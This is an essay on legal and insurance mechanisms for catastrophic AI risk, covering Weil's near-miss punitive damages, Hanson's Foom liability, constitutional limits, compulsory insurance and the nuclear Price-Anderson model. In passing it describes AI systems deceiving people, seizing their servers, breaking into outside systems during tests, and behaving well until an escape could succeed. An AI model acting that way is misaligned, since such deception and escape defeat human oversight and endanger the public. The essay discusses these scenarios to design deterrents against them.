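In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages S for one plaintiff are

S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. Cₚ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause, so Cₚ/Cₜ is the plaintiff's share. Eₚ is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, Eₚ is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 per cent, Eₚ is 0.2. Eₐ is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

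Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, so N is $1 billion. If the developer should expect ten near misses, each with $2 million of compensation and the same elasticity, each plaintiff receives

$1 billion × (2/20) × 1 = $100 million

Now suppose that five of the injuries come from deception, with an elasticity of 0.9, and five come from arithmetic errors, with an elasticity of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so each deceived patient would receive $180 million and each patient harmed by an arithmetic error would receive $20 million. The total is still $1 billion, but the developer now has much more reason to prevent deception.

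The awards grow as near misses become rarer. If the chance of a single near miss is only 1 in 100, Cₜ is $20,000 and the award is $100 billion. Weil suggests that courts could estimate Cₜ from the harm the system has actually done, since its developer would probably withdraw it after the accident. When near misses are rare, this estimate makes the award too low. In this example, the single victim would account for all the actual harm, so the award would be $1 billion. With a 1-in-100 chance of owing that award, the developer would expect to pay only $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

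An award of $100 billion may itself be impossible to collect. If q is the chance of a near miss and A is the most the developer can pay, then, leaving aside ordinary compensation,

expected payment = q × min(N/q, A) = min(N, qA)

A developer that can pay at most $50 billion expects to pay the full $1 billion charge only if the chance of a near miss is at least 2 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, it expects to pay $500 million.

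### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a simpler version in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thought this unlikely but wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger was high and cost little if it was low. The owner of an AI system would be strictly liable for certain harms, would have to carry insurance, and would owe

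D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

where H is the victims' loss, M and F are numbers fixed in advance (M above 0 and F above 1), and k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitoring, underwent large changes in its values, fought its owners for control, or stole property.

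Suppose M is $1 million and F is 5. If a clinical trial did $2 million of harm and met three conditions, the developer would owe $375 million. If it met a fourth, the developer would owe $1.875 billion, so a dispute over whether the system could do a "wide" range of tasks might be worth $1.5 billion.

Hanson's formula is more automatic than Weil's, because a court would count how many of eight conditions apply instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Weil objects that some of the conditions are matters of degree and sees no good reason to weight all eight equally. More fundamentally, the formula has no term for the size of the risk, so the award would match the expected harm only by luck. Weil accepts that a legislature could write a better fixed formula into law if researchers found one whose inputs a jury could easily estimate.

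Eliezer Yudkowsky, who advocates halting advanced AI development, said he could see Hanson's scheme "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. The Bayesian Investor blog's reply, also called *Foom Liability* (2023), at first judged the scheme equivalent to a near-total ban, then backed it as a modest improvement on a pause. Hanson later added that most of the money should go to a wider group than the victims, and Weil would send part of it to an AI safety fund. Either change would preserve the deterrent without paying $100 million to a person with a $2 million injury.

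### The argument step by step

The case for near-miss damages rests on four premises:

1. A dangerous system will probably cause a near miss before it causes a catastrophe.
2. Courts can estimate the uninsurable risk without erring consistently in one direction.
3. Developers will take costly precautions to avoid rare but very large awards.
4. Those precautions will reduce the danger and not just the number of visible incidents.

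Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to the proposal and argues that the state should instead charge developers a fee for each training run. Trout has consulted for an AI insurance company, as Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Weil addressed much the same points in the interview with Filan.

| Trout's objection | Weil's answer |
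|---|---|
| Courts have never used punitive damages this way, and it may be unconstitutional | Legislation could authorise the awards and give developers notice |
| Harms that go along with the uninsurable risk may be hard to find | Developers need only expect a near miss to be likely; other policies must cover risks that give no warning |
| Courts' estimates would be ad hoc, vary widely and leave out available information | Rough estimates are enough if they are not biased, and regulators would need to know even more |
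| The signal to developers would be weak, and lawyers might be a safer investment than safety | Compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious decision-maker |

#### Whether near misses come first

The break-ins during tests in 2026 show that some dangerous failures appear on a small scale first. Weil also imagines a failed attempt to seize power, in which an AI system swindles people online and takes over the server it runs on before someone shuts it down. Hanson argued that the "foom" scenario requires so many specific steps that many more incidents should fall short of it than complete it. This is plausible for systems of moderate ability, but less convincing for a system that can predict that its developer would retrain it after a clumsy early attempt. Such a system might behave well until it could succeed.

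A court also can't consider a near miss unless it injured someone. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen and the pathogen failed to infect anyone, there would be no plaintiff, however close the world had come to a pandemic. With a contagious disease, there may be few outcomes between harming nobody and harming millions.

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the mechanism does not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. The risks it misses may include the worst ones.

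#### Whether courts can estimate the risk

Weil proposes that juries rely on safety tests. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could carry out a particular kind of attack, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If each is 1 per cent, the chance of that attack is 1 in 10,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route to harm the testers examined gives a minimum value for N, since there may be routes nobody has thought of. The jury would have to ask what a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated before the release. Jurors who have just heard about an accident may find it hard to ignore it when they judge that estimate.

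Testing is also a weak guide to very small probabilities. If a system behaves safely in all of n independent trials, the standard 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and supporting a rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million, even if the trials closely resembled real use. Expert testimony may not settle the probability either. In the dispute over bird flu research, the two sides' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of more than 30 million.

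Weil is right that juries' errors can cancel out when some awards are too high and others too low. If the correct award is $100 million, and half of juries award $10 million while the other half award $190 million, a developer still expects to pay $100 million on average. But judges often reduce large punitive awards and seldom raise small ones. If they cut every award above $100 million to that figure, the average would fall to $55 million.

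Weil's comparison with regulation is less convincing. In a 2025 post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argued that liability works without prior agreement about the size of the risk. This is true of compensation, because a court can measure an injury that has occurred. But to set punitive damages for a near miss, a court must quantify the risk itself. A regulator, by contrast, can order a developer to disconnect a test from the internet without estimating the probability of extinction.

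#### Whether developers respond to rare, large awards

No developer has faced an award of this kind, so the evidence is indirect. Ramakrishnan cites a summary of empirical studies which found that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the monetary penalties do. If so, a public trial over a near miss might encourage caution even if the courts later reduced the award, but the exact amount, which Weil's formula is designed to get right, would matter less to developers.

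Trout's worry about lawyers is strongest when estimates vary widely. If spending $20 million on better experts would halve a $1 billion award, a developer would gain more from that than from most safety measures. It could also wait until after an accident to hire the experts, whereas it has to pay for safety beforehand, without knowing whether an accident will ever happen.

Very large awards may encourage recklessness. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer that expects a ruinous judgment might "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks that could earn enough to keep it in business. Near-miss damages could create this danger after an accident that injured a few hundred people, whereas ordinary damages create it only after a very large disaster.

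A developer that dismisses the risk may also expect no near misses and so ignore the threat of damages. Compulsory insurance would help, because the developer would have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe. However, some states, including California and New York, do not let insurance cover punitive damages, so a legislature that wanted insurers to check safety in this way would also have to change that rule.

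#### Whether developers would only hide the warning signs

Weil's formula partly protects against developers that prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. If a developer cut the expected number of near misses from ten to one but left N unchanged, the award in the remaining case would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, so the developer would save nothing in punitive damages.

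The protection ends when the award exceeds what the developer can pay. For the developer with $50 billion, lowering the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would cut the expected payment from $500 million to $50 million, even if a catastrophe were as likely as before. A developer might do this by training its system not to deceive the people most likely to notice and complain. Weil told Filan that the scheme could fail this way. The elasticity term is meant to prevent this, but it has no effect if there is no case to apply it to.

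Companies can also avoid the charge by concealing risks. Ramakrishnan observes that a company's safety research can help plaintiffs show that the company knew about a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. This gives the company a reason not to test. It may also have a reason to publish a model's weights, because victims find it harder to trace an attack to a model that anyone can run privately. Near-miss damages would strengthen both incentives by making reports of small failures with potentially catastrophic causes the most expensive reports a developer could make, even though other developers and regulators need those reports most.

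Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that fail to employ independent evaluators. As with fines for forbidden laboratory work, the penalty would have to make up for the chance of escaping detection. If a developer had a 20 per cent chance of being caught hiding a $100 million near miss, total damages would have to exceed $500 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, and wants the law to empower officials or independent experts to check that developers are investigating their risks. That would restore part of the discretionary oversight that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

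### The limits in US law

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, not for negligence alone. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it released a model and then argued that nothing could have reduced the risk of egregiously dangerous behaviour. Existing law may therefore reach the most careless developers. It is much less likely to reach one that took every known precaution and still left a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the kind of case Weil's proposal is meant to cover.

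The U.S. Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million on $1 million of compensation. It held that defendants must have fair notice of how severe a penalty may be, and that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. The Utah Supreme Court then reduced the award to about $9 million. At nine times compensation, each near miss in the worked example would yield $18 million instead of $100 million. Ten near misses would recover 18 per cent of the $1 billion. In the version with a 1-in-100 chance of one near miss, the developer would expect to pay $180,000.

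The Supreme Court's later ruling in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) is an even greater obstacle. It held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. A court may consider the potential harm to the plaintiff, but at $9 million per death, a 1-in-10,000 chance of one person's death is worth only $900. Nearly all of the $1 billion represents the risk to everyone else. Jurors may consider that risk when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was, but they may not add its value to the damages.

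Appellate courts review the size of punitive awards afresh instead of deferring to the trial court (Zubrzycki, 2020, North Carolina Law Review). Even so, the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), a part of the US Chamber of Commerce that campaigns for limits on lawsuits, complains that punitive awards of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars now occur regularly and that many survive review.

Weil does not expect courts to make the necessary changes. They have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule in more than 25 years, and Weil's version departs further from precedent. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement for AI and publish the formula in advance, which would do much to provide fair notice. But it could not override the Supreme Court's rulings on the size of awards or on harm to other people.

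A civil penalty paid to the state would avoid the rules on punitive damages, and officials could impose it for a near miss that injured nobody. But it would have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and a penalty based on a hypothetical catastrophe might not. Lawmakers have so far preferred much smaller sums. California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI developers to report on their risks and safeguards, limits financial penalties to $1 million per violation. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts this cap with the focus on liability in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

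## Making sure the liable party can pay

A defendant cannot pay more than it has, however much a court awards. Suppose an AI developer with $10 billion in assets could do $100 billion of harm in an accident. It could spend $200 million to lower the chance of the accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which would reduce the expected harm to society by $1 billion. But because the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it might owe. The same limit applies to near-miss damages.

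*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises a complication that the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out. If an accident bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so the expected cost of care is less than the amount spent. In the example the difference is tiny, because the developer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding bankruptcy and bearing the $200 million cost, which makes the expected cost $198 million. If the precaution instead lowered the chance of an accident from 60 per cent to 59 per cent, the expected cost would be only $82 million and the developer would take the precaution. Beard's effect therefore does little to encourage precautions against rare catastrophes.

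Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. In a 2025 article, Cristian Trout examined whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because their main assets were software and staff, and staff can leave after a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors who already knew about the accident. A liability of $1 trillion would have exceeded the net assets of any of these companies.

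### Minimum assets and posted bonds

The simplest remedy is to bar a company from a dangerous activity unless it owns enough to pay for the harm. If the law required $25 billion in assets, the precaution in the example would save the developer $250 million, so it would be worth buying. Officials would check the company's accounts and let its owners decide which precautions to take. Moral hazard would arise only where the harm exceeded the company's assets.

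Such a rule shuts out small developers, including careful ones. It also has to count only assets that would keep their value after an accident, which a developer's shares and reputation might not. A large company could try to avoid the rule by moving risky research into a subsidiary with just enough money to comply, so the law might need to make the parent company liable too. A larger stake also doesn't correct a founder's mistaken belief that an accident is impossible.

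A posted bond is a deposit that a company makes with the state before it starts work and gets back if it finishes without doing harm. Mining and oil companies often post bonds to guarantee that they will clean up a site. The deposit stops owners from paying out the money as dividends or losing it on other ventures. But a developer that deposits its existing $10 billion still has only $10 billion at stake. To put more at stake, it would need to raise new capital. If another $10 billion cost the developer 10 per cent a year and earned 4 per cent in the deposit, the bond would cost it $600 million a year, three times the price of the precaution.

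Nobody has to monitor the developer if the bond is a cash deposit. Companies can often buy a guarantee from a surety company instead, which gives the surety a reason to inspect, because it pays if the company cannot. The surety can demand repayment, so the company's own money remains at risk, but this threat has little effect once the company is bankrupt.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can put more money at stake than the developer owns. Suppose the law requires a policy that pays the first $20 billion of damages. The insurer's expected payout is $400 million at a 2 per cent chance of an accident and $200 million at 1 per cent. If the insurer can verify the precaution and passes on the whole saving, the premium falls by $200 million. The developer's own $10 billion is still at stake for damages above the policy limit, so the precaution also cuts its expected losses by $100 million.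 The precaution is now worth $300 million to the developer, which will therefore buy it.

If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the precaution, the premium does not change and the precaution is worth $100 million, as before. The policy also gives the developer less reason to fear smaller accidents. Without insurance, it would pay for a $5 billion accident itself, but with the policy it might pay only the deductible (the part of each claim that the customer covers) and a higher premium the following year.

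Insurers can limit this moral hazard by raising the deductible, inspecting the company, refusing cover until it adopts a safeguard, or rejecting a claim if it broke the terms of the policy. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to protect accounts with more than a password. Insurance has to be mandatory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to pay for protection from damages it could escape. In the example, the developer's expected loss without insurance is $200 million, half the fair premium for the policy.

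Economic theory gives no general answer on whether to require insurance or assets. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an asset requirement might work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size. A company that would go bankrupt either way gains nothing by making an accident smaller, but an insurer that covers the whole loss would save money. Insurance loses this advantage if the policy is small compared with the harm. If a policy covers $20 billion of a $100 billion harm, a precaution that halved the harm would save the insurer nothing, because it would still owe the full $20 billion.

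Large companies often insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. A captive can satisfy a legal requirement to carry insurance, but it has little independence from the people it would need to restrain.

### Industry mutuals

Suppose five developers with $10 billion each form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and each promises to pay up to $5 billion if another has an accident. The four other members would then cover $20 billion of the harm one member caused. If that member took the $200 million precaution, the others' expected losses would fall by $200 million and its own by $100 million. The others would have a reason to make the precaution a condition of membership, or to help pay for it.

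Members of a mutual would know more than an ordinary insurer about what goes wrong in their industry, and could lend engineers to inspect one another. But they might go easy on companies that could later inspect them, or refuse to let rivals into their laboratories at all. A more basic weakness is that all the members depend on the same technology. If an accident led governments to shut down similar models everywhere, members could lose their revenue just when the mutual asked them to pay.

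### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can borrow and tax on a scale that no insurer can match. It is often already an implicit insurer, because companies and victims expect its help after a disaster. Companies pay nothing for this protection, and expecting it weakens the incentive to take care. An explicit guarantee at least allows the government to charge companies for the protection.

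In the example, the $20 billion policy and the developer's own $10 billion leave $70 billion of the harm uncovered. If the government covered the rest for a fair fee, it would charge $1.4 billion at a 2 per cent chance of an accident and $700 million at 1 per cent. The precaution would then save the developer $700 million on the fee, $200 million on the premium and $100 million in its own expected losses. The total of $1 billion equals the precaution's value to society. The government could also lower the fee for a precaution that made the accident smaller.

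This result depends on a fee that reflects each developer's care. Trout points out that the US government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. A comparable charge on the computing power behind an AI model would reward care no better than the flat taxes described earlier. To charge careful developers less, the state would have to inspect developers and estimate how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe. Officials may have secret information about weapons and hacking that private insurers lack, but they would face the same uncertainty that makes a tax on AI hard to set.

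Trout would return the fees to the industry to fund safety research, using a matching rule called quadratic financing. If developer i gives cᵢ to a project, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, including $12 million from the fund. A project receives only $4 million if one developer gives the full amount. This favours research that many developers value, such as a better way to detect deception, over research that helps only one of them. Developers could exploit the rule by agreeing to support one another's projects.

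The guarantee could not be honored after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or claim. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges this and treats the fee in such cases as a Pigouvian tax.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

A developer could also sell catastrophe bonds. As with the pandemic bonds, a third party would hold the investors' money, but an AI accident would trigger payment to victims. The money would be available even if the developer and its insurers failed.

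The interest rate would depend on how dangerous investors thought the developer was. If a safe investment pays r and investors expect to lose everything with probability p, a bond that leaves them no worse off on average pays

R = (r + p) / (1 − p)

With r at 4 per cent, R is 6.12 per cent if the chance of an accident is 2 per cent, and 5.05 per cent if it is 1 per cent. By halving that chance, the precaution would save the developer about $10.7 million a year in interest on a $1 billion bond. Real investors would also want a premium for bearing the risk.

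Investors would rely on auditors to judge how safe the developer was. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient. Moral hazard would also grow after the sale, because a fixed interest rate would not rise if the developer cut its safety team. Adjusting the rate each year based on a new audit would reduce this problem.

The trigger is harder to design than one for storms or disease. If the developer wrote it, investors would demand more interest for vague wording but accept less for a trigger so narrow that it would almost never pay. The lowest rate could therefore go to the bond that protected victims least, so a legislature or regulator would have to set minimum terms. Size is another obstacle. The World Bank's pandemic bonds raised $320 million, and a bond of that size would add only about $3 million to the value of the precaution in the example.

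The table compares the remedies for the developer with $10 billion in assets. Without any of them, the precaution costs the developer $200 million and is worth $100 million to it.

| Remedy | Who monitors the developer | Moral hazard that remains | Value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets of $25 billion | Its owners; officials check only the accounts | Harm above the developer's assets | $250 million |
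| Posted bond from its existing $10 billion | Its owners, or a surety if one guarantees the bond | Harm above the bond and any other assets | $100 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | The insurer | Insured losses, unless price or terms reflect care | $100 million to $300 million |
| Mutual with $20 billion from other members | The other members | Shared losses, if members are lenient | $100 million to $300 million |
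| State cover for $70 billion, on top of the insurance | Officials and the insurer | The state's share, if the fee ignores care | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Catastrophe bond of $320 million | Investors and auditors | Less care after the sale | About $103 million |

### The US nuclear scheme

The United States has combined several of these remedies since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers would not cover the worst accident at a nuclear power plant, and utilities were reluctant to build plants without cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the scheme as three layers:

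1. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear power industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. Operators pay into this layer only after an accident, up to a maximum for each reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised that maximum to about $158 million in October 2023, so with some 95 reactors the layer would now come to about $15 billion.
3. The government covers the rest. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of the first two layers, and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims above it.

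Terms fixed in advance determine payment under the first two layers, but payment above the cap would need a new political decision. The scheme is therefore least automatic for the largest accidents.

The scheme gives several parties a reason to monitor the operators. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer, has a monopoly on some of the required cover and puts considerable effort into preventing losses. Operators may also have to pay for accidents at one another's plants. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls the scheme a successful precedent for AI and expects insurers to act partly as regulators without replacing government regulators. The insurers' effect on the industry's safety record is hard to separate from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also licenses and inspects every plant.

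#### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for the risk above it. Suppose an accident could do $215 billion of harm and the cap is $15 billion. If the chance of that accident is one in a million per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $200,000 a year per reactor. If the chance is one in 10,000, the subsidy is worth $20 million. Published estimates span much the same range. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

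Defenders reply that the scheme has earned the government money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the net revenue as positive but modest, and credits the Act with giving insurers the confidence to take on more risk. The revenue is weak evidence that the scheme isn't a subsidy, since anyone who guarantees against a very rare disaster should expect to collect fees for decades before paying out.

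A better defence of the cap is that bankruptcy would have limited an operator's payments anyway. A utility with $5 billion could not have paid $215 billion, so the cap took little from victims. The shared layer also provides them with far more than the utility could. The cap is probably still a subsidy, but a smaller one than the uncovered harm suggests.

This defence does not apply to the richest AI developers. A $15 billion cap would protect a company with $300 billion in assets from damages it could have paid, which would weaken its incentive to take care. A legislature that adapted the nuclear scheme for AI could keep the insurance and the shared layer but drop the cap.

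### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers reduce harm only if their influence on customers outweighs the moral hazard they create. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this requires that customers take too little care to begin with and that insurers be able and willing to correct that.

Trout expects insurance to help most with large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who might be hurt by a product can often avoid a company with a bad record, but outsiders can't put this pressure on it. Competition can make developers even less careful. A developer that pays for safety research bears the whole cost while its rivals copy the results, and one that delays a release may lose customers for good. Founders may also be overconfident. For the largest developers, Trout considers these problems more important than the inability to pay full damages,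 because these companies already have so much to lose that insurance would add little. Trout's example of such an accident was an AI model that escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. Within a year, models from several companies had broken into outside systems during tests.

Whether insurers correct these problems depends on how much they compete. An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the benefit if a rival then offers the first insurer's safer customers a lower price. A monopoly insurer keeps more of the benefit, and a few large insurers can sometimes fund the work together. US car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes, which millions of drivers would struggle to organise themselves.

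An insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping customers avoid blame for them, and the liability rule affects which it prefers. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by its industry's standard practice, so a monopoly insurer might want that standard to stay low. Strict liability removes this incentive because the insurer pays for the harm regardless of standard practice.

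#### The record of cyber insurance

According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff use the record of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to judge the risk of an individual AI company. Insurers may instead base premiums on a company's size and industry, which are easy to verify, but then a company cannot lower its premium by improving its safety. Trout also argues that insurers have sometimes helped customers evade liability, citing work by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods on how lawyers handle data breaches.

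Trout replies with figures on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio for the year was 32.4 per cent, lower than in previous years. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Trout blames these losses on the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected networks, and notes that losses and premiums later fell.

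A low loss ratio shows that insurers charged enough in total to cover claims, but it doesn't show whether they made anyone's computers safer, which is the question Schwarcz and Wolff raise. Trout concedes that the figures reveal little about how well insurers price individual customers, and that insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding catastrophes from their policies.

Trout's better reply is that even a crude premium can discourage a company from doing too much of a dangerous activity. If the premium doubles when a developer releases twice as many AI agents, the developer has a reason to release fewer. A flat tax has the same benefit and the same defect. Cyber insurers also compete for a very large number of customers, whereas an insurer of frontier AI would have perhaps five or ten and could study each closely. The record of cyber insurance is therefore a less certain guide, but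 Schwarcz and Wolff's doubt remains until an insurer shows that it can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

Insurers do worst with risks they have not thought of. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models before 2020 and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of their policies covered pandemics, which the insurers believed they had excluded. A new kind of AI accident could surprise insurers in the same way.

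### Trout's proposed mandate

Trout rejects a broad mandate that would make many AI companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for the business and wait to see what claims came in, the largest developers would use captive insurers, which they own themselves, and policies would probably exclude the catastrophes that matter most.

The recommended mandate would require each of the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The law would bar captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, and require an insurer with a high credit rating. Insurers told Trout that a few companies might offer several hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6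 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout, compared with typically 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for cyber insurance. Trout expects that nobody would sell a policy for much more than $500 million.

The government would therefore have to get an insurer set up. Trout proposes that it encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers refuse. A mutual should be cheaper than a pool because it would return any surplus to its members. Either body would probably have a monopoly, which Trout sees as an advantage because it could invest in research without rivals sharing the benefit.

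The amount is small compared with the harm. In the example at the start, a $2 billion policy would raise what the $200 million precaution is worth to the developer from $100 million to at most $120 million, so the developer would still refuse to take the precaution. The mandate would have to work mainly through inspections, conditions and shared research, which makes it more like a private regulator than a price on risk. Its success would depend on the insurer's power to refuse cover. If a developer could not legally operate without insurance, refusal would amount to a ban, and a mutual insurer would be deciding whether to shut down one of its owners.

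Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI and could gain from a mandate. The article says the company did not pay for the research. Its case for a mutual or a pool does not obviously promote a private insurer, but its evidence still deserves more weight than its optimism about what insurers could do. The article acknowledges that private inspection could leave the state without expertise of its own, but responds that insurers sometimes develop safeguards that governments later require, as happened with airbags.

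### The market in 2026

Insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from general liability policies, which most businesses carry. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that exclude harms arising from generative AI. The first excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The second excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, and expected many to adopt them soon.

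When an insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the business using the AI has to pay for that harm itself. This gives it more reason to supervise its AI systems, but only for losses up to the value of its assets. Victims bear any losses above that limit, which a small shop or clinic reaches quickly.

John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, described AI claim activity as "very limited" in October and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in wide cover, but the difficulty is real because when an AI system contributes to an ordinary loss such as a fire or a data breach, it may be impossible to separate its part from the other causes.

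Some insurers have begun to sell policies that cover AI explicitly. But almost all existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout for a single incident. Trout expects the market to fail at $500 million, which is half of 1 per cent of the $100 billion accident in the example.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to strengthen the AI insurance market. Allen wants insurance to speed up AI adoption. This goal differs from Trout's and can conflict with it, because insurance that makes businesses comfortable using AI also leads them to use it more. Whether total harm rises or falls would depend on how much safer insurers made each use.

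When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It is, however, consistent with Trout's figures on insurers' capacity.

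Anthropic's shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and the filing discloses the risk before they buy. People outside the company could lose much more without having agreed to the risk, and they might have to compete with its business partners for its assets. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller sum than a catastrophe could cost.

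## Keeping the mechanism in force

After a company has paid for a new plant, the government sets most of the carbon prices the plant will face, and by then it may have good reasons to lower them. This is the problem of time inconsistency, in which the policy that was best for the government to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

### Why a promised price may not hold

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never pay for dams. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams.

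Carbon prices can fail in the same way. Suppose a steelmaker could spend $500 million on a plant that would cut its emissions by 1 million tonnes a year for ten years. Each tonne does $80 of harm, and the government announces a carbon price of $80 a tonne for the whole decade. Leaving aside discounting and running costs, the plant would prevent $800 million of harm and save the company $800 million in tax. Society and the company would each gain $300 million after the cost of the plant.

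Once the plant exists, it will run whatever the carbon price is. The government could then drop the price to gain something else it wants, such as lower energy bills before an election. If it values that gain at $100 million, after allowing for any extra emissions elsewhere, its payoffs are:

| | Government keeps the price | Government drops the price |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds the plant | $300 million | $400 million |
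| Company does not build | $0 | $100 million |

The government does better by dropping the price whether or not the company builds. A company that foresees this will not build, so the government ends up with $100 million instead of the $300 million it would have had if it could not change its mind. Mash, Helm and Hepburn (2003) describe the same temptation in *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation*, and list lower energy prices, redistribution and electoral success among the reasons to give in to it.

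Kydland and Prescott's model has two periods. Companies make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S is the benefit to society. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ will set it so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made in advance has an extra term:

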